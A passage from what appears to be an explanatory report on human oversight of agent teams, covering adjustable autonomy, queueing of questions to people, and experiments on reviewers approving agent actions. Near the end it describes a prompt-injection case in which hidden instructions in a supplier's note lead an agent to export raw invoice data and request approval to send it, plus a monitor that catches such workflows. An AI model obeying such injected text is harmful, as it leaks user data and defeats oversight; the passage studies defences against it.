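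In one case, the agent was clearly right to postpone the meeting. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* reports that when Tambe got stuck in traffic on a trip to collect a visitor from the airport, his agent detected the delay from his GPS position and had the meeting postponed without asking him.

Teams of language models also have easy ways to gain time. A coding agent waiting for an answer can take on an unrelated task, or write code that will be needed whichever option the person chooses. But other agents on the team may continue with work that depends on the answer. If they guess and build on the guess, the delay becomes increasingly harmful, because each hour of work adds to what they may have to redo.

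### Choosing the strategy automatically

The equations compare strategies for fixed inputs, but the inputs can change while Friday waits. If the user leaves the office, for example, an expected wait of five minutes may become an hour. Friday therefore needs a plan for every situation that might arise, not just the best strategy at the start.

Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, the one-agent planning model introduced at the beginning, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. For a meeting, the process consists of:

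- states, which include who holds the decision, whether anyone has answered, the time relative to the meeting, the user's location and the number of times the meeting has been postponed;
- actions, which are asking the user, waiting, postponing the meeting by various amounts, cancelling it, and announcing that the user will or won't attend;
- probabilities that the user will answer, or move somewhere else, in the next interval;
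- rewards for holding the meeting and for having the user there, minus the costs of keeping people waiting, rescheduling and interrupting the user.

A message to a mobile phone is a greater burden than a dialogue box on a workstation. The harm from postponing a meeting depends on how many people are attending, how long the delay is and how soon the meeting is due.

A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds the best policy. It starts with a provisional value for each state and updates these values in rounds. In each round, for every action available in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow, then keeps the highest total as the state's new value. When the values stop changing, the policy is to take the action with the highest total in each state. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, many of them because the process divided time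 very finely.

For one class of meetings, the policy was to ask the user, wait if no answer came, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. Before it starts, this method compares the total disruption from 50 short delays with the disruption from one long delay, so it can reject the short delays, unlike the decision tree.

Planning for every state is unnecessary if the situation hardly changes from one decision to the next. Electric Elves also held automatic auctions to choose who would speak at the group's research meetings. Members' agents placed bids, and either the auctioneer agent or the human team leader chose the speaker. The agent had to decide when to stop waiting for more bids or for the leader's choice. Conditions were similar each time, so the researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code for the strategy HA. In a comparison using the records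 of three auctions, the two versions closed the first with 25% and 26% of the available time left, the second with 14% and 20%, and the third with 29% and 23%.

### Seven months in the office

Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, ranging from fewer than 20 to more than 250 per user. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, counting those cancelled because, for example, somebody was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of a user's delays on its own. The agents chose the research-talk speaker in five of seven auctions. The team leader chose in the other two, under exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

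Scerri and colleagues report that after they introduced the Markov decision process, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were typically like asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about delayed meetings because the agents sent them instead.

This was a serious test, with real meetings and people who would notice if the system failed. But it had no comparison group, and the users included the people who had built the system and wanted it to work. The records also don't show how many of the delays were necessary. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting, so part of the improvement may have come from people adapting to the agents.

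Scerri and colleagues checked whether the agents chose sensible strategies by calculating the expected utility of four strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. H means asking the user.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Same meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
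| Same meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Same meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Same meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The fourth strategy, waiting without limit, had values from −277 down to −2 × 10¹⁷. These losses come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, and no delayed meeting could really do that much harm. But even if the harm grew much more slowly, it would be a bad idea to leave a room full of people waiting indefinitely.

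Asking before acting more than doubled the expected utility in most cases. Asking made no difference for a passive participant in a large meeting who was away from the department, because the answer would probably arrive too late. Adding a delaying action in that case reduced the expected utility from 14.6 to 7.7, but it made little difference in most of the others.

The Markov decision process's strategies closely matched these calculations, apart from any delaying actions at the start. This is a large exception, since the strategies began with two delaying actions in four of the six cases. Scerri and colleagues explain that the delays gave Friday time to reduce its uncertainty, a benefit that the simpler equations don't include. That is plausible, but it means the equations explain when Friday asked and when it took decisions back better than they explain why it postponed so many meetings.

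### Does this apply outside one office?

Scerri and colleagues also generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. Each had a random response rate and decision quality. One agent could always answer immediately but made the worst decisions. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially, at a rate that varied between problems. In 70% of the problems, the best strategy transferred control more than once.

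The best strategy depended heavily on how fast the harm from waiting grew. When it grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to ask the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, it was usually best to give that person a short time to answer and then let the agent decide. The more complicated strategies were best at rates in between, but few had more than seven steps. The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew the random values, so it doesn't predict how often a real team would need such a strategy.

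They also applied their equations to other people's systems. One was LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999. Its method assumed that the user would answer promptly, so it chose only between acting, not acting and asking. With no penalty for waiting, the equations gave the same choices as LookOut's method. As the penalty grew, the better choice between asking and acting could change, which LookOut's method did not take into account.

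For a set of remotely controlled robots, the equations reproduced the general finding that more autonomous robots lose less performance when their operator neglects them. This is weak support for the equations, because the robot results already existed when Scerri and colleagues chose how to represent each control system.

The Electric Elves process divided time into steps, which can be a problem in an emergency if the best time limit is shorter than one step. *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) describes a system that instead planned in continuous time and allowed an action to be interrupted at any point. The system also planned for disagreements between a person's decision and an agent's, whereas the Electric Elves process assumed that any answer from the user was correct. The researchers tested the system in a disaster-response simulation.

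Late answers can cause such disagreements. A commander may choose the hospital a minute after the agent has sent the truck to the warehouse. Scerri and colleagues suggested that the agent could take a reversible action and let the person undo it afterwards. This avoids most of the wait, but it works only while the truck can still turn around.

### Where the inputs come from

The method depends on numbers that somebody has to supply. Response times are the easiest to supply, because a team can record them. In Electric Elves, people took an average of about five minutes to respond at a workstation, an hour by handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a research talk.

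The other inputs rested more on judgement. Scerri and colleagues assumed that the user's decision was about as good as Friday's in some cases and ten times as good in others. They also assumed that rescheduling a full lecture room late on a Friday afternoon was about ten times as disruptive as rescheduling a small informal meeting. Users could correct some of the resulting behaviour with the fixed constraints described earlier, without having to express what they knew as a probability or a level of disruption.

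To see how much errors in these numbers might matter, the researchers varied the main costs and rewards one at a time. For each value, they counted the states in which the policy was to ask the user, to postpone the meeting, or to announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. Near the values used in the office, small changes had little effect. At other values, small changes sometimes altered the policy dramatically, particularly changes to how much a meeting was worth without the user.

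Friday asked for help in the most states when postponing was moderately harmful. If postponing was only slightly harmful, Friday could safely decide alone, because its mistakes did little damage. If postponing was very harmful, it could confidently decide not to. Friday also asked in the most states when keeping colleagues waiting was moderately harmful, but for a different reason. If keeping them waiting was very harmful, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow answer.

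Friday asked fewer questions as the expected response time rose, with a sharp drop at a certain point. Fewer questions may therefore mean that an agent expects no answer in time, not that it has become more competent. If people answer slowly, agents will start making decisions that people were supposed to make, even though nobody changed the rules.

These experiments measured how much the policy changed, but not how much worse the results became. The earlier meeting example gives some idea of the harm. Suppose Friday expects an answer in five minutes, but the user has left the office and will take an hour on average. The wait cost after t minutes is 0.05t², and acting at once would be worth 6. With its eight-minute limit, Friday's strategy is worth about 3.6, a loss of 2.4. Without a limit, it is worth −350. A time limit is therefore useful even when it seems unnecessary based on the agent's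 estimates, because it limits the loss if those estimates are wrong.

For a large team, the method's most important limitation is that it treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent might do better to keep waiting if it knows a coworker's agent is about to postpone the same meeting. They also warn that handing a user many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely.

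Suppose five agents each hand the same person a decision like the one in the example, and the average time to an answer rises from five minutes to 25. Each agent's best limit on waiting falls from eight minutes to 1.6. Each then has a 6% chance of getting an answer within its limit, so the five together get about 0.3 answers on average, compared with 0.8 for one agent asking alone.

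## Who should answer, and which question comes first?

When five agents hand decisions to the same person, each decision delays the others. A team therefore has to choose who makes each decision and in what order. The design that Scerri, Sycara and Tambe described in 2004 included a way to choose the person but not the order.

### One small program per decision

The design gives each decision its own mobile program, which can move between computers and take its data along. Suppose nobody has taken the search role at fire X.

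1. A proxy notices the unfilled role and creates a mobile program for this decision alone.
2. The program fetches an estimate of how busy each person is.
3. It uses these estimates to build a transfer-of-control strategy, such as asking the first commander, waiting three minutes and then deciding for itself.
4. It travels to the chosen person, or makes the decision if the strategy gives it that job.
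5. It ends as soon as the decision has been made.

The workload estimates matter because the best decision-maker may have a long queue. Suppose the first commander's decision is worth 10, but she has five questions waiting. The second commander's decision is worth 8, and he has none. If each answer takes a minute, she will answer after six minutes and he will answer after one. If waiting reduces a decision's value by 0.5 a minute, asking her is worth 7 and asking him is worth 7.5, so the program should ask him. With the accelerating loss used earlier, 0.05t², she is the better choice, at 8.2 compared with 7.95.

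Scerri, Sycara and Tambe admit three faults in this design. First, the person sees the question without its context. Second, no question has priority over another, so a commander may deal with an idle drone before a building with people in it. Third, each program treats its decision as independent of the others. If ten programs fetch the same workload estimates at once, all ten may send their questions to the second commander, and the last will wait ten minutes for an answer that was estimated to take one minute.

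### How quickly a queue forms

If 80 agents each ask one question every half hour, and each question takes a person one minute, answering them all takes 160 minutes of work an hour. Three people have 180 minutes between them, so they would be busy 89% of the time.

The people answering could keep up easily if questions arrived at regular intervals, but questions usually come in clusters. The next table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random, that the time per question varies randomly around its average, and that whoever is free takes the next question.

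| People | Average time per question | Share of time busy | Average wait before a person starts on a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 seconds | 89% | 2.4 minutes |
| 3 | 65 seconds | 96% | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 70 seconds | over 100% | keeps growing |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 67% | 17 seconds |

Five extra seconds per question nearly quadruple the wait, and ten create more work than three people can handle. This also affects the time limits in the agents' strategies. An agent that gives up after eight minutes will usually get an answer when each question takes five extra seconds, but often won't when it takes ten.

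A busy hour can cause delays that last for several more. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams made up of people and agents, calculates the backlog in each work period as the old backlog plus new questions minus answered ones, with a minimum of zero. It also assumes that agents ask more questions as flaws accumulate in the code. Suppose the wind turns, and the 80 agents ask 240 questions in one hour instead of 160. Three people can answer 180, which leaves 60 unanswered. When the rate returns to normal, they can answer only 20 extra questions an hour, so they need three more hours to catch up.

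Many of these questions may be unnecessary. If only one flag in six is real, as in the earlier example, people spend about 135 of the 160 minutes on false alarms.

One advantage of larger teams is that a shared queue becomes more efficient as it grows. Suppose 1,200 agents ask questions at the same rate and 45 people answer them. If the people work in 15 separate groups of three, each serving 80 agents, the average wait is 2.4 minutes. If all 45 share one queue, they are just as busy, but the average wait falls to about four seconds. A question waits only when all 45 are occupied, which is about a third of the time, and then one of them finishes a question every 1.3 seconds on average.

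This works only if any of the 45 can answer any question. A fire chief can't replace the mayor, and a database specialist may know nothing about payments. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore accounts for both the differences between people and a limit on how many cases each can take in a short period, such as a day. A workload that looks balanced over a month may still be too heavy on some days.

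### Ranking robots that need help

Robotics researchers have studied how to share a few people among many machines. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider delivery robots that travel through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck, for instance in a pothole. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps it. An operator can also steer a moving robot past a difficult spot.

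Computing the best allocation for the whole fleet soon becomes impractical, because the number of situations the fleet can be in grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues instead give each robot a score called the Whittle index. Suppose each step of help carried a penalty. The score is the penalty at which helping the robot and not helping it would be equally good, so a robot with a higher score is worth helping even at a higher penalty. If there are two operators, they help the two robots with the highest scores.

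A program can calculate each robot's score separately, so robots can join or leave the fleet without changing the others' scores. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the average cost stayed within 13% of the lowest possible. In larger simulations, the ranking did better than three simpler policies, including one that sent operators to stuck robots at random.

Dahiya and colleagues assume that the operators are identical, that the robots don't affect each other and that the chances of success and failure are known. In their model, a stuck robot can't free itself, but a language-model agent with a question can often continue without a person's help, because the answer may be in an old message or file.

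### Agents that can search, ask or keep working

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include this possibility. In their example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and lacking one specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search earlier orders for the specification, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while the question is open.

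The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. A purchase is complete when its agent has the specification and has finished the other work. The aim is to minimize the expected total of four costs:

- w for each period in which a purchase is unfinished, which is higher for urgent purchases;
- c for each search;
- κ for notifying the manager of a question;
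- η for the manager's time in answering it.

The agent doesn't know whether the specification is in the records. Suppose it is there with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

For example, if p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the specification isn't there.

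Now suppose the agent has already asked, has no other work left and finds the manager unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the amount in the bracket, which is the manager's time plus an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are both 1, a is 50% and c is 0.1, that saving is 3. The agent should stop after five failed searches, since a sixth would have only a 2% chance of success.

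When the agent should first ask depends on how disruptive the notification is. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if κ is 1.5 but wait until three searches have failed if κ is 8.

### Why a busy agent may need to ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to interrupt anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose that w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, the manager is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the specification. One search is enough to find out. Their formulas give these expected costs:

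| Other work left | Search first | Ask immediately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search for the specification first, because it would otherwise be idle while it waited for the manager's answer. An agent with other work should ask the manager immediately. If the manager is available, the answer arrives while the agent finishes that work, which a search would have delayed. If the manager isn't available, the agent searches, and it withdraws the question if it finds the specification.

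This result depends on the option to withdraw. If an agent had to stop searching once it had asked, its best choice would be to search first, at an expected cost of 3.60. Being able to withdraw lowers the expected cost to 3.55, but the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

The difference in cost is small, but in this example the agent that interrupts the manager more often makes better use of the manager's time. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would therefore favor the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also compared optimal policies across many other settings for a single agent. When the agent could search repeatedly, an extra period of work increased the expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings. Withdrawal reduced the total cost in all of them, and in 19% to 40% it also increased the number of answers.

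### Why no separate score gives the best order

With several agents, a simple system would score each question on its own urgency and its agent's chance of finding the answer, then send the manager the highest-scoring question. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order.

The proof uses three purchases whose agents have no other work. The manager is always available. Each search costs 0.01, and each question costs 0.10 in total. One search shows whether the specification is in the records.

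| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only A and B are open. If the manager answers A while B's agent searches, the first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. B's search has a 90% chance of failing, in which case B needs another period and an answer, which cost 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, the total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135, so the manager should answer A first.

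Adding C reverses the order. The first period now costs 5.61 in either case.

- If the manager answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will then need the manager. The expected total is 7.65.
- If the manager answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, and only C will then need the manager. The expected total is 7.36.

To get both cases right, a score based only on each purchase's own situation would have to rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second. It can't, because nothing about A or B changes between the two cases, so their scores stay the same.

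Although this rules out a perfect score, a score can still be useful. The two orders differ in cost by under 1% with two purchases and about 4% with three. A ranking like that of Dahiya and colleagues may therefore be good enough for many teams, and it is much simpler to run.

### Putting a price on shared attention

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that considers the agents in pairs. For each agent i, a program first calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost if that agent had the manager to itself. For each pair, it calculates V_ij, the lowest expected cost if the two shared the manager. The difference,

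V_ij − V_i − V_j,

is the price of sharing the manager's attention between them. Suppose two agents have no other work and can't find their answers by searching, their purchases have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The manager should answer the more urgent question first, so the other agent waits two extra periods on average. The price is 2.

The program estimates the total cost from any situation onward by adding the individual and pairwise costs. In each period, it compares possible plans for who asks, who gets an answer, who searches and who works. It chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. With 48 agents there are 1,128 pairs, but each decision takes only 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

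The policy is optimal when at most two agents still lack their specifications. When every answer must come from the manager because no search can succeed, the policy is within a factor of two of the optimum. When searches may still succeed, the guarantee depends on a condition that takes about as much computation to check as finding the best policy.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 invented cases that were small enough to solve exactly, with three or four tasks each.

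| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent question first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

The pairwise policy reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with the last three rules. Most of that improvement comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly, which the method also does without the pairwise prices. Adding the prices saved only 1.1% on average in these small cases. The savings grew with the number of tasks and were 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

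Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out the purchases. Each agent had to find the cheapest supplier that met an unstated limit on delivery time. A search returned six documents, and most or all of them were misleading, for example because they were drafts or listed outdated requirements. The researchers ran ten sets of four purchases in each of four settings.

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though in one it tied with two other policies. It helped most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of success, and a successful one saved 4.5 for an agent with no other work, so the expected benefit was 1.08, less than the cost of searching. If a second agent was also waiting, a successful search also saved that agent an average of four periods of waiting, which raised the expected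 benefit to 2.04. With the pairwise prices, agents therefore searched more and asked three questions per set instead of four. This reduced costs by 11% on average, but the savings varied too much across the ten sets for that figure to be reliable. The theoretical model predicted 9%.

This tested scheduling more than it tested agents or people, because the agents made no mistakes and the manager was a script that always returned the right answer.

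### What the policy takes for granted

The model assumes that a central controller makes every decision, knows all the probabilities and can rely on every answer. Wang and colleagues tested the policy with wrong probabilities. In 144 of the four-task cases, its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74% above it, but in one case the cost was 10% above the optimum. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability, the policy did worse on average than the version without pairwise prices.

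The manager in the model also comes and goes at random and answers one question at a time. Real people often check in, answer several questions and leave, so agents should have their questions ready when a person arrives.

The most important assumption for an agent team is that the purchases share only the manager. Coordination decisions, however, are often connected. If three crews ask about the same truck, one answer may settle all three questions, and three separate answers may contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' prices measure how much questions delay one another, but not whether the answers are compatible.

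### A short central list

The team members can still find the decisions that need a person, because they need only local information to notice an unfilled role or an impossible task. Local information may not be enough to put those decisions in order, because the best first question can depend on which others are open, as the example with three purchases shows. The mobile programs of 2004 had no place to compare the open questions.

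A shared list of open questions would provide one, and it would be much smaller than the full coordination state. With 160 questions an hour and three people, an average of about nine questions are waiting or in progress. At 200 tokens each, they take up 1,800 tokens, whereas the full contexts of 80 agents, at 100,000 tokens each, take up eight million.

The pairwise policy requires somewhat more information because it also determines whether agents search. For each task, it uses the costs and probabilities, the amount of other work remaining, the number of failed searches and whether a question is open. At 50 tokens per agent, that is 4,000 tokens for a team of 80. The costs must be on the same scale, or an agent that rates everything as urgent will always go first.

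The list can also reveal connections that no member could see. If a truck breaks down and each of a dozen crews reports that its plan is late, all the reports reach the list within a few minutes. A person or program can notice that they mention the same truck and replace them with one question.

But like a task board, the list can go out of date. An agent that finds the answer itself has to withdraw its question, or a person will spend time on a decision that no longer matters. The list could also fail, so agents should keep the time limits and cautious defaults in their own strategies.

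### What a request must contain

A person who reaches the right question still has to understand it. In 31 of the reports of file problems described earlier, an approval request didn't show what the action would do. Such requests therefore occur alongside real harm, but the reports don't show that better requests would have prevented it.

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, recommends giving the reviewer the relevant evidence, the proposed action, any remaining uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that each request should be linked to the work it has paused. Zhou's proposed display also shows how each option is predicted to affect progress, risk and cost. These are design recommendations, not measured results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states that it did not measure reviewers'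 time, how thoroughly they review, or how many defects they miss.

A request about the search role might read: "The search role at fire X has been unfilled for ten minutes. Six searchers are at other fires and two have not replied. We don't know whether anyone is inside. The truck and hose crew are waiting. Should we continue without a search, suspend the plan or cancel it? If you don't answer by 14:20, we will suspend it and the crew will go to the warehouse."

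The commander can see from the uncertainty in the third sentence which fact would settle the matter, and she may be the only one who has it. She also knows from the deadline and default what will happen if she deals with something else first.

An average adult would take about 17 seconds to read this request. At that speed, 20 extra words take about five more seconds, which would raise the average wait in the earlier three-person queue from 2.4 minutes to nine. But context can save time if the person would otherwise have to look for it, so the request should contain what nearly every reader needs and link to the rest.

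## Do teams do better when people make these decisions?

Even a clear request to the right person doesn't help a team if the agents would have decided just as well. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) had reasons to expect people to decide well, but they called it an open question whether people make better coordination decisions than agents.

Finding out whether teams do better when people make these decisions requires real people and a comparison with the same team deciding alone. Electric Elves had real users but no such comparison. The simulation in the 2004 paper had a large team but no people, and the experiments that did make the comparison had teams of three to ten machines.

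### Eighty aircraft and two programs

The two commanders of the 80 simulated munitions were programs standing in for people. They took between five seconds and two minutes to answer a question. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe ran six scenarios ten times each. Each run involved about 100 coordination decisions, many of them about long-running plans. About 20% went to the commanders. The agents kept the rest, mainly because the commanders were busy.

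The mechanism worked in these 60 runs. The team found decisions, sent some to a commander and dealt with the others itself. The runs can't show that people improve the results, because the commander was a program that paused before answering and had none of the experience, outside information or authority that make a person worth asking.

The 20% figure suggests a limit on how much people could contribute. Suppose a person's decision is worth 50% more to the team than an agent's. If people make 20% of the decisions, and all decisions matter equally, the total value rises by only 10%. It would rise further if people made the most important decisions, but the 2004 design didn't rank questions, so which questions reached a commander depended heavily on who was free.

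### People directing fire engines

A year later, some of the same researchers tested real people on decisions of this kind. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulated city in which fires spread to neighbouring buildings and someone has to decide which fire engine goes where. A person acted as incident commander, with a map of the city, a list of the tasks the agents had handed over, and a three-dimensional view of the streets to "walk" through.

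The experiment compared four strategies.

| Strategy | Who assigns the fire engines |
|---|---|
| Team only | the agents, working as a team |
| Person only | the commander |
| Individual agents, then person | each agent acts for itself and passes on tasks it can't do immediately |
| Team, then person | the agents try as a team and pass on the tasks they fail to assign |

Three people took part, with teams of 4, 6 and 10 fire engines. Schurr and colleagues averaged the number of buildings saved over three runs for each combination. Each person commanded 27 runs.

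With four engines, the strategies that involved a person generally saved more buildings than the team did alone. With ten engines, the team alone beat every other strategy for two of the three people. Two of the people saved fewer buildings under both mixed strategies when the team grew from four engines to six.

Schurr and colleagues attribute the decline to human involvement, because the team on its own kept improving as it got more engines. We can't tell from this what the people did wrong.

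A person's limited time could explain much of it. Suppose an engine works on a fire for two minutes and then needs a new assignment. The agents assign it instantly, while a person takes 20 seconds but makes assignments worth 50% more. If the engine doesn't have to wait while the person assigns other engines, it completes a cycle every 140 seconds. The person can make at most three assignments a minute, enough to keep seven engines on that cycle.

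| Fire engines | Value per minute, team only | Value per minute, person only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

With ten engines, the person's better judgement no longer makes up for the time engines spend waiting. But this calculation predicts only that a person's results level off as the team grows. The drop between four engines and six suggests that the people also made worse decisions when they had more engines to direct, or that their assignments clashed with what the agents were already doing.

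Teams sometimes did better when agents and people split the work. With four engines, all three people saved more buildings when the team tried first than when everything was left to the person. In some cases, having agents act individually before asking the person worked even better, which surprised the researchers. No strategy was best in every case, so Schurr and colleagues conclude that a team should be able to switch strategies, and even leave people out in extreme circumstances.

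Three people are too few to show how common this pattern is. They also faced the same fires in every run, so they could learn the scenario. That practice should have helped them, so it probably doesn't explain why they sometimes did worse than the agents. The experiment mainly tested skill, because none of the commanders had news from the mayor's office, and the score counted buildings, so nobody had to decide whether saving a hospital mattered more than saving a warehouse.

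### Helping robots that get stuck

In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, people helped a robot team that already had a plan. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes how three robots attached a beam to connecting pieces called nodes. A crane braced a node, a mobile robot brought the beam, and a third robot tracked the parts with cameras. A remote operator could take over a robot's task and leave afterwards. Sellner and colleagues call this sliding autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy.

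| Mode | What the operator does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | nothing | 75% |
| Help on request | works on something else until a robot asks | higher for one operator, no better for the other |
| Shared initiative | watches throughout and can take over at any time | generally higher |
| Remote control | controls every step | 96% |

A successful assembly took 729 to 911 seconds on average by remote control, and 437 to 492 seconds in the other three modes. So the robots could gain some of a person's reliability without becoming much slower. The operators also rated remote control about twice as demanding as the two modes in which they shared the work.

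These times leave out failed runs, which makes the robots look better than they were. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the team can start again, the robots alone need about 600 seconds per completed assembly (450/0.75), compared with about 850 by remote control (820/0.96). The robots are still faster, but remote control makes sense if a failure does lasting damage.

The difference in reliability is based on a small number of runs. The robots failed in six of 24 runs on their own and in one of 24 under remote control. Both operators were members of the project. Sellner and colleagues had hoped to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than the experts. A team that hands a problem to an untrained person may therefore get much less help than these results suggest.

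The robots decided when to ask by comparing how long the task would probably take if the operator made the next attempt and if they made it themselves. They based these estimates on that operator's past performance and the number of earlier failures, because a failed attempt makes another failure more likely. But they ignored how busy the operator was, so a skilled operator could get one request after another. One of the two operators found this mode frustrating.

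Asking for help also depends on the robots noticing that something has gone wrong. In the help-on-request mode, the operator's screen was off and only a sound announced a request. Sellner and colleagues point out that this mode gains little if the robots detect few of their failures. In that case, the researchers would prefer an operator who watches all the time, which is possible with three robots but not with a thousand agents.

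These results support asking a person when a machine is stuck. They are weaker evidence for asking a person to make coordination decisions, because the operators mostly dealt with problems inside one task, such as a jammed beam. The team's coordination depended on the operator keeping to the plan. When an operator used the crane to brace a node, the camera robot detected that the node was in place, and the other robots carried on. But if the operator did extra jobs or undid earlier work, the robots could lose track of what to do next.

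Operators who have been busy elsewhere first need to find out what has happened. In a second experiment, 32 people played a video game between requests. At each request, they watched a replay of a robot trying to dock a beam and said which of seven errors had made it ask for help. More context improved their answers but took up more of their time. They answered fastest after five to ten seconds of replay from one camera plus a simple diagram, and most accurately after 20 seconds of replay. Extra cameras also improved accuracy.

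### Approving what language-model agents do

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a script answered the purchasing agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had people answer agents' requests for permission.

In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

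Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests were legitimate, and half broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
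| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts probably helped too, but after statistical adjustment the effect could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions whether or not the facts were organized.

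In ordinary work, probably far fewer than half of requests break the user's instructions. The results below are for a hypothetical agent team that makes 1,000 requests, 50 of which break the user's instructions. They assume that people judge the requests as accurately as in the experiment and take the median time for each.

| | No review | Short description | Organized evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
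| Forbidden actions carried out | 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Legitimate actions refused | 0 | 79 | 135 |
| Reviewing time | none | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

People who see the organized evidence stop about 15 more forbidden actions than people who see the short description, but they also refuse about 55 more legitimate ones and spend almost five more hours reviewing. That is worthwhile if a forbidden action would send customers' data to a stranger, but not if somebody could easily undo the action. People would probably become less alert if only one request in 20 were forbidden, so the real figures could be worse.

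Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind the display, which traces how an agent produced each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor and the volunteers were tested on different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person is not the best way to enforce a rule that a user has already stated clearly.

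The monitor gave a separate verdict when its record of the history was incomplete. In this test it blocked those actions too, but they are good candidates for a person to decide on, because a person may know where a file came from.

The experiment measured whether people approved the right actions, not whether the agents finished their tasks more successfully. Unpaid volunteers judged invented situations, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

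### Approving without checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence, explains only part of the wrong approvals in this experiment. People who saw a short description had almost no way to detect the problem with the invoice file. People with the organized evidence had the facts on the screen and still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. Some had misunderstood the facts, since the group got 18% of the comprehension questions wrong.

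The sabotage experiment mentioned earlier is a clearer case, because the developers who accepted malicious code after an explicit warning had the information they needed.

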